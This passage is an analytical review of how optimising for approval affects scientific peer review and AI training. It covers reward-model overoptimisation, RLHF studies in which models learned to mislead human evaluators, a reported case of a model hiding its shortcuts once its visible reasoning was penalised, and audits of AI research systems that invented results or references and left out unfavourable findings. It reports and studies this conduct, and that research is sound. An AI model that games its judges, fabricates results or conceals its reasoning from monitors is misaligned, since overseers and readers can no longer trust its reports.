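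When reviewers put less effort into checking papers, researchers gain more from tailoring their work for acceptance. If such tailoring also leads to more submissions, or to papers that take longer to check, reviewers in turn gain more from superficial reviews.

Let x be the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work and y the share of reviews that are cheap. The advantage of acceptance-oriented work over exploration is α + βy, and the advantage of cheap reviewing over careful reviewing is γ + κx. Suppose α and γ are both −1, and β and κ are both 2. The advantages are then 2y − 1 for authors and 2x − 1 for reviewers, so both thresholds are one half:

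- If fewer than half of reviews are cheap, authors do better by exploring. If more than half are cheap, they do better by aiming for acceptance.
- If fewer than half of authors aim for acceptance, reviewers do better by being careful. If more than half do, cheap reviewing pays better.

The same rules can therefore produce two stable outcomes. In the first, every author explores and every reviewer is careful. In the second, every author aims for acceptance and every review is cursory. In either case, anyone who switches alone loses one unit of payoff. Under the second outcome, an author who returned to exploration would face reviewers who don't reward it, and a reviewer who became careful would spend more time without changing what authors submit.

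Where the community ends up depends on where it starts. Liu and colleagues assume that people gradually copy whichever choice is rewarded more. If authors and reviewers adapt at the same speed, x changes at a rate of x(1 − x)(2y − 1), and y at a rate of y(1 − y)(2x − 1). When x + y = 1, these rates are equal and opposite, so the total stays at 1. No community can cross this line. Communities with x + y below 1 move toward the careful outcome, and those with x + y above 1 move toward the low-effort one.

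For example, suppose 60% of authors aim for acceptance and 30% of reviews are cursory, so the two shares add up to 0.9. At first, authors move towards exploration while reviewers become less careful. But the share of authors aiming for acceptance falls below half before the share of cursory reviews rises above it, so reviewers become careful again and the community recovers. If 45% of reviews are cursory to begin with, the two shares add up to 1.05. Authors and reviewers change in the same ways at first, but cursory reviews become the majority before most authors have turned to exploration, and exploration dies out.

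These numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real authors or reviewers. Liu and colleagues say the same of their own main example, in which authors switch to acceptance-oriented work once a quarter of reviews are low-effort. Two stable outcomes exist only if low-effort reviewing favours acceptance-oriented work strongly enough and that work adds enough to reviewers' burden. If either effect were absent, the cycle would break.

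Liu and colleagues also assume, rather than show, that acceptance-oriented research is worse. In their main example, the conference accepts 65% of papers under either outcome. They value an accepted exploratory paper at 1 and an acceptance-oriented one at 0.6, so the average scientific value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39 when exploration disappears. If they valued an acceptance-oriented paper at 1.2 instead, the average would rise to 0.78, but authors and reviewers would behave the same way. The number of accepted papers is therefore not evidence of which outcome is better for science.

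A conference could escape the low-effort outcome by paying for careful reviews of a random share of submissions and basing its decisions on those reviews. With both thresholds at one half, it would have to cover more than half of submissions to make exploration worthwhile even when every other review is low-effort. In the main example, the required share is 75%. Liu and colleagues also simulated a temporary reward for careful reviewing in a community where 80% of authors aimed for acceptance and 80% of reviews were low-effort. If the reward lasted long enough to move the community past the dividing line, careful reviewing kept spreading after the reward ended.

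Faster production can drive out exploratory research even when most reviewing is careful at the start. When Liu and colleagues doubled the number of papers that acceptance-oriented authors could submit, such work was rewarded more than exploration, even if every review was careful. Exploration then died out in their simulations.

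## Training AI models to win approval

Researchers can study the effects of optimising for approval more easily in AI models than in scientists. They can ask a model questions with known answers, reward it when a judge approves of what it writes, and measure approval and correctness separately. They can also vary how strongly they optimise the model for approval. With scientists, nobody can rerun a career with weaker incentives to publish, and it can take years to find out which published results are true.

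Many of these experiments use reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a judge gives it a score called a reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training needs far more scores than people can supply, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, usually comparisons between two answers, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model's scores are a proxy for human approval, which may itself be a proxy for correctness.

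### Pushing a learned score too far

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far a language model can be optimised for a reward model's scores before those scores become unreliable. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large reward model's scores instead. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of the comparisons. They then optimised language models for the smaller models' scores, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, in which a model generates n answers and the one with the highest score is kept.

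At first the true score rose along with the learned one. Beyond a certain point it fell, while the learned score kept rising. For best-of-n selection, the gain in true score closely followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far selection moves the model's answers from what it would normally write, α is how quickly the true score rises at first, and β is how quickly the benefit wears off. For best-of-n, d² equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β.

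Suppose the gain peaks at the best of 1,000 answers, where d is 2.43. At the best of 60,000, the most the OpenAI team tried, d is 3.16 and the formula still gives 91% of the peak gain. The gain would not disappear until about 50 billion answers. Under this formula, selection can therefore go well past its best point and lose little of the gain.

Reinforcement learning can move a model much further than selection can, because each step starts from the model that the last step produced. It also has to move the model further to produce the same gain or loss. At its peak, it reached a higher true score than selection did.

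Stricter selection lowered the true score, which would not have happened if the reward models' errors had been like those in the example of the best of 100 papers. The errors must therefore have been heavier-tailed or more closely tied to the content of the answers.

Reward models trained on more comparisons withstood more optimisation, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, but did not exploit the reward model's mistakes any more.

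Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much extra data helps. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and K is the permitted distance from the original model (d² in the notation above), the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K).

The smaller of K and ln M limits the gain, so more optimisation stops helping once K exceeds ln M, and more data helps only after that point. Data helps slowly because the formula contains a logarithm. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

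Their experiments covered this range, and the formula fitted the results well even when random noise changed about a third of the comparisons. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted almost as well as the square root of ln M, so the exact curve is uncertain. Either way, each further improvement takes many times more data. If the same is true of scientific reviewing, collecting more reviews will let developers optimise against an automated reviewer only a little harder.

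Both studies used a large model's opinion as the truth, so they show what happens when one judge imitates another imperfectly, but not whether the large model is right. Aouad and colleagues also reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model by reinforcement learning.

The rise and fall is common but not inevitable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes work on best-of-n selection that found four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise and fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. A reward model that scored every answer two points too high would be inaccurate, but optimising its score would do no harm because it would still rank the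 answers perfectly.

Approval can also rise while quality stays the same. Wahi reports that an automatic search rewrote the instructions for a system that looks for defects and explains its findings. One revision raised the share of explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

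### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained for approval mislead people, and not only reward models. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed a full set of tests.

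For the reading task, they trained models with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots' answers. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. This reward imitated the human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Its correlation with the evaluators' judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63).

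People then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether a model had written each answer before or after training. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

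| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

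Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort does not explain this.

The trained models' mistakes were harder to see. On the reading task, models had invented evidence even before training, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing and the arguments contradicted themselves less often. Incorrect programs became more tangled and harder to read, and could still pass every test an evaluator wrote.

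When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The training method could therefore improve correctness, but whether it did depended on the reward.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the reading experiment's original code and found serious problems. The program cut the passages given to the model so short that, according to another AI model's assessment, about 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage at all. A model in this position can mostly only guess, and its reward depends on how convincing the guess sounds.

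Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 70%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed near 50%.

They then went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, so access to the full passage accounted for most of the improvement. But unlike in the original experiment, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The original fall therefore seems to depend on the particular model or instructions.

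Members of the original team replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because real evaluators do not have time to check a long document. They added that many developers have to shorten texts to save computing power. The first point reasonably describes a hurried reviewer, but it does not justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer, since a scientist can normally read their own data.

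Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three cases and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. In the programming task, the original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. This truncation may have exaggerated the effect, but nobody has shown that it caused the effect. The combined evidence supports the claim that training for approval can make models more misleading when the judge cannot check the answer, particularly if the model has little chance of getting it right. This claim is narrower than the original title, and the evidence does not show that ordinary training on human feedback usually has this effect.

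Penalising what a judge can see may also lead a model to hide it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that accidentally penalised a model's visible reasoning. Words associated with taking shortcuts became 61% less common, while signs of actual shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

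### Training against an opponent or a checker

Other experiments found that optimising for persuasiveness can make judges more accurate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of reading questions as Wen's team. Two AI debaters read the passage and argued for opposite answers. The judge could not read the passage, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in it.

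Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters to be more persuasive. Wen's experiment had the opposite result, even though its evaluators could see more of the passage than these judges could.

Some of the improvement came from judges hearing about the passage, which would have helped even without an opposing debater. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) separates this effect from that of having an opponent by comparing debates with advice from a single person, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing from one adviser. The debaters and advisers were people, so the study measured the value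 of an opponent but not the effect of training AI models.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about long passages before an AI judge, and the judge's accuracy rose by about four percentage points. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge produced no such improvement. The gain from debate is small, but this is the most direct evidence that an opponent changes what a model learns from seeking approval.

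Debate helps less when the judge already has all the information. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that AI judges did better with debates than with a single adviser on every task tested. But judges with debates did clearly better than judges answering alone only when the debaters had a passage that the judge could not read. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

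A checker can play a role similar to an opponent's. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained models to solve school maths problems and a smaller model to check the solutions. They rewarded one solver for correct solutions that the checker accepted and another for incorrect solutions that it accepted. They then retrained the checker on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

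The checker became harder to fool, and the solver rewarded for correct solutions became more accurate. People with limited time also became better at judging that solver's work, even though the training used no human judges. But they became worse at judging the work of the solver trained to deceive. Kirchner's team could keep the first solver from learning the same tricks only because they knew the right answers and never rewarded a wrong one. A research system investigating an open question would have no such answers to check against.

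### A paper writer and its automated reviewer

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*, applied approval training to whole scientific papers. They began by training an automated reviewer, CycleReviewer, on reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. They also trained a writing model, CycleResearcher, to imitate 12,696 papers that machine learning conferences had accepted. The two models then worked in a loop:

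1. CycleResearcher reads a list of references with their abstracts and writes three papers.
2. CycleReviewer imitates several reviewers and gives each paper an average score from 1 to 10.
3. The training program pairs the highest-scoring paper with the lowest-scoring one, and adjusts CycleResearcher to make papers like the better one more likely.
4. The new version writes more papers, and the process repeats.

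To save time, Weng and colleagues had CycleResearcher make up its experimental results instead of running any experiments. They state this openly and warn against using the system to write real submissions. They intended other models to run the experiments eventually.

CycleReviewer gave papers by the smallest version of CycleResearcher an average score of 5.36, compared with 5.69 for papers that conferences had accepted, 5.24 for preprints by human researchers, and 4.31 for papers by The AI Scientist, an earlier automated research system. Without the approval training, CycleResearcher would have scored 5.12, so the training added only 0.24 points. Having the system write 100 papers and keep the best added much more, raising the average to about 7.02.

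Three experienced reviewers then each scored ten of these best-of-100 papers, without knowing who had written them, and gave them an average of 4.8. The average ICLR 2024 submission had received 5.5 from its own reviewers, and the average accepted paper 6.4. CycleReviewer had therefore rated the selected papers well above published work, while the experts rated them below the average submission. Different people scored the selected papers and the ICLR papers, so the comparison is rough, but the gap of more than two points between CycleReviewer and the experts is too large to ignore.

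The experts still preferred CycleResearcher's papers to The AI Scientist's, which averaged 3.6, so the automated reviewer ranked the two systems correctly. But Weng and colleagues did not ask the experts to score any papers from before the selection or before the approval training, so these figures don't show whether the extra points CycleReviewer awarded reflected an improvement that people would notice.

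CycleReviewer had looked accurate before anyone optimised for its scores. When Weng and colleagues compared its scores with the average score from a paper's other reviewers, its typical error was 0.92 points, against 1.16 for an individual human reviewer. But this comparison favours scores close to the average. If less than half of the variance in individual scores comes from differences between papers, giving every paper the overall average score would produce a smaller squared error than a typical reviewer's. On accept-or-reject decisions, which are a fairer test, CycleReviewer was right about as often as a single human reviewer (74% against 75%).

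The soundness ratings, on a scale of 1 to 4, are more worrying. CycleReviewer gave the made-up papers an average of 2.71, human preprints 2.70 and accepted papers 2.83. Most of the preprints presumably reported real experiments. An automated reviewer that rates invented results as highly as real ones cannot reward a system for doing the experiments.

The papers might still contain good ideas or sensible plans for experiments. Somebody would have to carry them out to know, as researchers did in the study by Si and colleagues, where the AI's ideas lost their early lead.

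### When seeking approval rewards being right

A simple calculation helps to explain why approval training improved correctness in some experiments and not in others. Suppose a model is correct in a share c of cases, and a judge approves correct answers with probability a and incorrect ones with probability b. The approval rate is then

ca + (1 − c)b.

The model can raise its approval rate by being correct more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. If a fraction c of its answers are correct, and the judge approves a fraction a of correct answers and b of wrong ones, each extra percentage point of correctness adds a − b points of approval, and each percentage point added to b adds 1 − c points. The reward for being correct therefore depends on how well the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones.

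For example, suppose the model is correct half the time and the judge approves 80% of correct answers. The table shows how much approval the model gains from a ten-point improvement of either kind.

| Wrong answers that the judge approves | Gain from ten points more correctness | Gain from wrong answers that are ten points more convincing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 points | 5 points |
| 30% | 5 points | 5 points |
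| 70% | 1 point | 5 points |

As wrong answers become more convincing, the reward for being right shrinks, so training can increasingly reward misleading the judge. This may partly explain why the true score in some experiments rises and then falls. Early in training, many bad answers are easy to recognise, and a model gains approval by avoiding them. Later, the judge misses most of the remaining mistakes.

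The outcome depends on both what the model can learn and what the judge can see. In Wen's reading experiment, the model had little chance of raising c because it usually could not find the answer in the shortened passage. With the full passage, it could learn to answer correctly, and the reward model had a better chance of recognising correct answers.

An opponent keeps b low because it can win by pointing out where a debater misrepresents the passage, and the judge can check the quotations. The mathematics checker had a similar effect because its developers kept retraining it on new wrong solutions. But a model trained against a fixed reward model can keep exploiting any scoring mistake it finds.

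The experimental results in CycleResearcher's training were all invented, so c was zero for them. Their approval rate was therefore b, and the only way to raise it was to make the invented results more convincing. A system that ran its experiments could raise c instead, but training for approval would encourage this only if its reviewer could tell real results from invented ones.

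## Papers written by automated research systems

Unlike CycleResearcher, many automated research systems write code and run their own experiments, so auditors can check their results for errors by comparing a paper with the code and data behind it.

### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

The best-known of these systems is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers. *Nature* published their account of it, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The system works on machine learning, where experiments can run entirely on computers. A user gives it a topic, and its newer version then goes through four phases:

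1. Ideas: a language model proposes hypotheses and ways to test them, searches the literature, and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. Experiments: the system writes code, runs it, and branches out into many variations. A language model chooses which branches to develop further.
3. Writing: the system fills in a conference template using its notes and plots, and adds citations.
4. Review: an automated reviewer reads the finished paper and scores it.

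The system described in *Nature* uses two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 for ideas and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for code. Its developers did not train these models on review scores, as Weng and colleagues did with CycleResearcher, but approval still influences the system. In an older version, the model is instructed to act like a doctoral student eager to publish important work. In the newer one, a model chooses between branches based on both the method's performance and how good the plots look. Developing the best-performing branch also favours results that random error has made look better, as happens when an editor picks the best of 100 papers. The system can reduce this error by repeating experiments from different random starting points.

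### The workshop test

In 2025, with the organisers' consent, the developers submitted three of the system's papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR workshop that welcomed negative results. Its reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave one of the system's papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two fell short. The successful paper reported that a method for helping neural networks to generalise had not worked as hoped.

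This was a milestone for AI, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the research. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three typical submissions each had an independent 70% chance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). The result doesn't show that the papers were worse than average either, because three typical submissions would have at most one acceptance about 22% of the time.

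The three papers were also not typical of what the system writes. Lu and colleagues picked the most promising work by hand at each stage, and checked that the code ran and did what the paper described. They point out that without this filtering, the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at a greater total cost. Someone would still have had to find the good ones, so the test measured the system together with the experts who chose from its output.

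Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) adds that the organisers never made a final decision on the successful paper because the developers had agreed in advance to withdraw it. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, though they could still have rejected it. The developers reviewed all three papers themselves and concluded that none was good enough for the main conference.

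### The automated reviewer's mistakes

The developers wanted to grade more papers than people could read, so they built an automated reviewer. It uses o4-mini, another OpenAI model from 2025, to write five reviews of each paper under the NeurIPS guidelines and combine them into a decision. To test it, they compared its decisions with ICLR's past decisions. Some of the older ones might have been in the model's training data, but those from 2025 were not.

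Their main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the percentage of rejected papers that it also rejects. Random guessing would give 50%.

| | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Accepted papers that it passes | 48% | 83% | 83% |
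| Rejected papers that it passes | 17% | 45% | 52% |

The human figures come from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and measure how well two committees' decisions matched. They cover different papers from a different conference, so the comparison is rough.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the automated reviewer performs about as well as human reviewers. Its balanced accuracy supports this, but it makes the opposite kind of mistake. Human reviewers reject about half of the papers that another committee would accept, while the automated reviewer passes about half of the papers that the conference rejected. If a conference accepts 32% of submissions and the error rates for 2025 apply, only 43% of the papers the automated reviewer passes would be ones the conference accepted, compared with 57% for human reviewers.

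Passing bad papers is a more serious mistake than rejecting good ones when a system can keep submitting papers. If a system writes four papers that the conference would reject, and the reviewer's mistakes are independent from paper to paper, the automated reviewer has a 95% chance of passing at least one, compared with 53% for human reviewers.

The test also measures only whether the automated reviewer agrees with past decisions. A program that predicted those decisions perfectly would repeat the conference's mistakes, such as approving false results that the original reviewers had believed.

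### How similar automated reviews are

Combining five reviews removes less error if they share the same mistakes. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had automated reviewers assess 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, using GPT-5.1 (from late 2025) and a version of Claude. They measured how similar the reviews were in language and content, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Automated reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews.

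The automated reviewers also reused phrases from one paper to the next. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of about 22% of the papers, while even the most common phrase in the conference's own reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%.

Automated reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. If these correlations held for every pair of reviewers, averaging the scores of any number of automated reviewers would raise the correlation with human scores to at most 0.15/√0.49, or about 0.21. Agreement among automated reviewers is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

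Baumann and colleagues also looked at 8,015 papers that had received both human reviews and reviews that a detection program classed as fully AI-generated. The average human score predicted the conference's decision better than the average AI score did, with an AUC of 0.82 against 0.71. Part of this gap may be because most of the conference's reviews were human, so the human averages were probably based on more reviews and less noisy.

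Baumann's team found that having a language model rewrite a paper can raise its scores from automated reviewers even if the science stays the same, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better research.

### Five audits

Five audits compared what automated reviewers thought of AI-written papers with what people found when they examined them. They covered different systems and generations of models:

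- The first version of The AI Scientist, using GPT-4o from May 2024. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, had it study how to make recommendation algorithms use less energy.
- Six research systems, most of them using OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025. For *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026), the systems worked on the topics of eight papers that had won awards at a leading conference.
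- Papers submitted to Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference that required an AI system as the main author. Its organisers describe it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025). Three models from 2025 reviewed the papers: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.
- Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, all from early 2026. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had each model write 39 papers across 13 areas of computer science, with little guidance.
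- FARS, a system built by the company Analemma. In *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), its developers report that it wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, at a cost of about $1,120 each. Volunteer experts reviewed most of them in March and April 2026.

| Audit | Papers | Automated reviewers | Human experts | Unsupported results or references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beel and colleagues | 7 | Rejected all 7 | Thought good venues would probably reject them | 4 of 7 papers had wrong or invented numbers |
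| Gaddipati and colleagues | 37, of which experts read 10 | Accepted 10 | Average scores from reject to borderline reject | 59% of expert reviews reported fabricated or unsupported claims |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 253, of which experts read 79 | Averages of 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2 out of 6 | Organisers accepted 48, using both kinds of review | About 56% of papers had at least one suspect reference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 117 | Averages of 4.2, 4.9 and 5.5 out of 10 | None good enough for a leading conference | About 38% of papers did not match their code or data |
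| Tang and colleagues | 166, of which experts read 140 | Average of 5.0 out of 10 | Average of 3.2 out of 10 | Reviewers flagged integrity problems in 28% of the papers they read |

The percentages in the last column measure different things, so they cannot show which system was most reliable. At Agents4Science, for example, a program flagged any reference it could not find on the web, so some of the flagged references may be real.

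### High scores and poor evidence

The FARS papers show how far automated and expert review scores can differ. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer that reads only the manuscript, gave them an average of 5.00, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. The experts' average was 3.23, even though their instructions were not to penalise short papers and to value well-tested negative results. The experts could also inspect the code, logs and raw data.

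Sixteen FARS papers received an average score of 6 from expert reviewers, but 14 of these had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with two or three reviewers, only two averaged 6. A system's developers could therefore report a much higher success rate by using fewer reviewers. The FARS developers were open about this problem, although two of them were also reviewers.

Although the automated reviewer was more generous in some ways, it gave a 6 or higher to only three of the 165 papers it scored, because its scores were bunched together. Zhang and colleagues found the same bunching when they used it on 200 human-written papers from ICLR 2025. Its average score was 5.59 for accepted papers and 5.34 for rejected ones, a gap of 0.25 points. The gap in human reviewers' scores was 1.52 points, though those scores had helped decide which papers were accepted. If the automated scores are normally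 distributed, an accepted paper would outscore a rejected one only about 60% of the time.

This reviewer gave Claude Opus 4.6's papers an average score of 5.45, slightly above that of a typical human submission. But the reviewer barely distinguishes accepted papers from rejected ones, so the score is weak evidence about whether Claude's papers were as good as people's.

Zhang's team also had all three models review every paper with access to its code and data. Two of the human researchers then examined each paper.

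| Model that wrote the papers | Score from the manuscript alone | Score with code and data | Papers that did not match their code or data | Papers with fake references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

Claude Opus 4.6's manuscripts scored higher than GPT-5.4's, although they were about six times as likely to misreport what had been done. Claude's lead shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09 when reviewers could see the code and data. Different programs produced the two sets of scores, so access to the code and data may not explain the whole change. The manuscript scores were still of some use in choosing a model, since they ranked Kimi K2.5, the least reliable of the three, last.

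GPT-5.4's results were more often correct as reported, partly because it attempted less. Most of its papers were empirical studies, and it often presented them as pilot studies with limited evidence. Many of the studies were too small to be very significant, and the researchers judged 41% of its papers to have too few experiments, compared with 26% of Claude's.

### What experts miss without the code

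*MLReplicate* comes closest to testing selection by automated reviewers, because experts read only the ten papers that those reviewers had accepted. The experts would have rejected most of them. But they did not judge the 27 papers that the automated reviewers had rejected, so the accepted papers may still have been better than the rest.

In this benchmark, the correlation between automated and human overall scores was 0.29. With ten papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strong or absent. Including only accepted papers also tends to weaken the correlation, as it did at NeurIPS.

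The experts may have missed some of the invented results. Any experimental results in CycleResearcher's papers are made up, yet the experts reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of those papers, the lowest rate among the four systems they assessed. The other systems' papers may have looked worse because some of their faults were easier to see.

Reviewers who could check the code gave lower scores to less trustworthy FARS papers. They flagged integrity problems in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a 0, and in only 2% of those that gave a 6. A reviewer who discovers an invented result will lower the score, so these figures don't show that someone reading only the manuscript would have been suspicious.

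The reviewer built into the first AI Scientist rejected all seven papers in the study by Beel and colleagues, but it overlooked missing sections and invalid experiments. It also rejected four out of five human papers that a conference had accepted. A reviewer that rejects almost everything will be right about most bad papers even if it can't identify their flaws. The 2025 version accepts papers too readily.

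At Agents4Science, Gemini 2.5 Pro called one paper "technically flawless", while a human expert suspected that it reported only the favourable results. Gemini's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 2.73 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5 and 1.09 for Claude Sonnet 4. Experts reviewed only papers whose scores from the three models averaged at least 4. Choosing papers by score tends to favour overrated ones, so the experts were likely to rate them somewhat lower than the models did.

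### Do better models write better papers?

Lu and colleagues report that the quality of The AI Scientist's papers rises with each generation of models. They compared papers written with models released from 2023 to 2025, and the release date explained about half of the variation in scores. Scores also rose when the system could run more experiments for each paper. The researchers take this as a strong sign that future versions will be much more capable.

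All of these scores came from their automated reviewer, so they show that newer models write papers that score higher with this reviewer. The papers may contain better research or only be better written. Extra experiments are just as ambiguous, because they can provide more evidence or just more results to choose from.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave an average of 2.29 to papers that the first AI Scientist wrote using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and 5.00 to papers by FARS, but human scores did not show the same rise. Experts in the CycleResearcher study gave the first AI Scientist's papers an average of 3.6, and a separate group gave FARS's papers 3.2. The two groups used different instructions, and only those assessing FARS could see the code, so these scores don't show that quality stayed the same. But they are a reason not to assume that quality doubled when the automated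 score did.

The strongest evidence of real progress is that newer systems can carry out experiments that older ones could not. Coding errors stopped five of the 12 experiments that Beel and colleagues tried to run with GPT-4o. About 18 months later, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 could run hundreds of experiments, repair faulty computing environments and produce a complete paper. The only technical problem people had to fix for it was a bug in the software that connected the model to its tools.

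More computing power alone does not seem to produce better papers. Zhang and colleagues reran eight of their topics with GPT-5.4 on much more powerful hardware, and its average score from reviewers with access to the code fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. They concluded that the model was limited by how well it designed experiments.

### Inability or approval-seeking?

An audit can show that a paper is wrong without showing why the system got it wrong. The system may have been unable to do the research properly, or it may have produced whatever would look good to a reviewer. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes of the first kind, but in the second case it may only make the papers more convincing.

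Some failures are clearly due to inability. One of Beel's experiments was meant to compare four settings of a method, but the system used the same setting every time. It then failed to rerun the standard method for comparison, and its paper presented the new method as more accurate, although this was impossible by design. The error helped the paper's case, but nothing suggests that the system made it for that reason.

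Auditors could check whether errors mostly make results look better. That would suggest approval-seeking, since honest mistakes should sometimes make results look worse. But a system that develops its best-looking results will tend to keep the mistakes that improve them and discard the others, so the published errors would be mostly favourable even if they all began as accidents.

Invented results are harder to explain as accidents. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes made up results after its experiments had failed, and Kimi K2.5 reported comparisons with other methods without running them. FARS's reviewers also found cases where the system had left out unfavourable results. One would expect this from a system trying to get a paper accepted. But a language model might also fill in a missing result because it learned from published papers, which nearly always contain a full set of results.

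A better test would change only what the system is rewarded for, as Wen and colleagues did when they rewarded a model for being correct instead of convincing. None of the five audits made this comparison, so their rates of unsupported results measure how unreliable the papers are, but not how much of that unreliability comes from seeking approval.

Exaggerated reports are ambiguous too. Suppose a model tries to invent a better training method, achieves only a small improvement, and describes it as a large one. The small improvement would show a lack of ability. The exaggeration could be an attempt to impress the reader, but the model could also have misjudged its own results.

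Kirgis and colleagues came closer to separating the two explanations by reading the full record of what the models did. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days and a $3,000 model-usage budget for each question. They told it that its paper would face a NeurIPS-style review, so it had reason to seek approval. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

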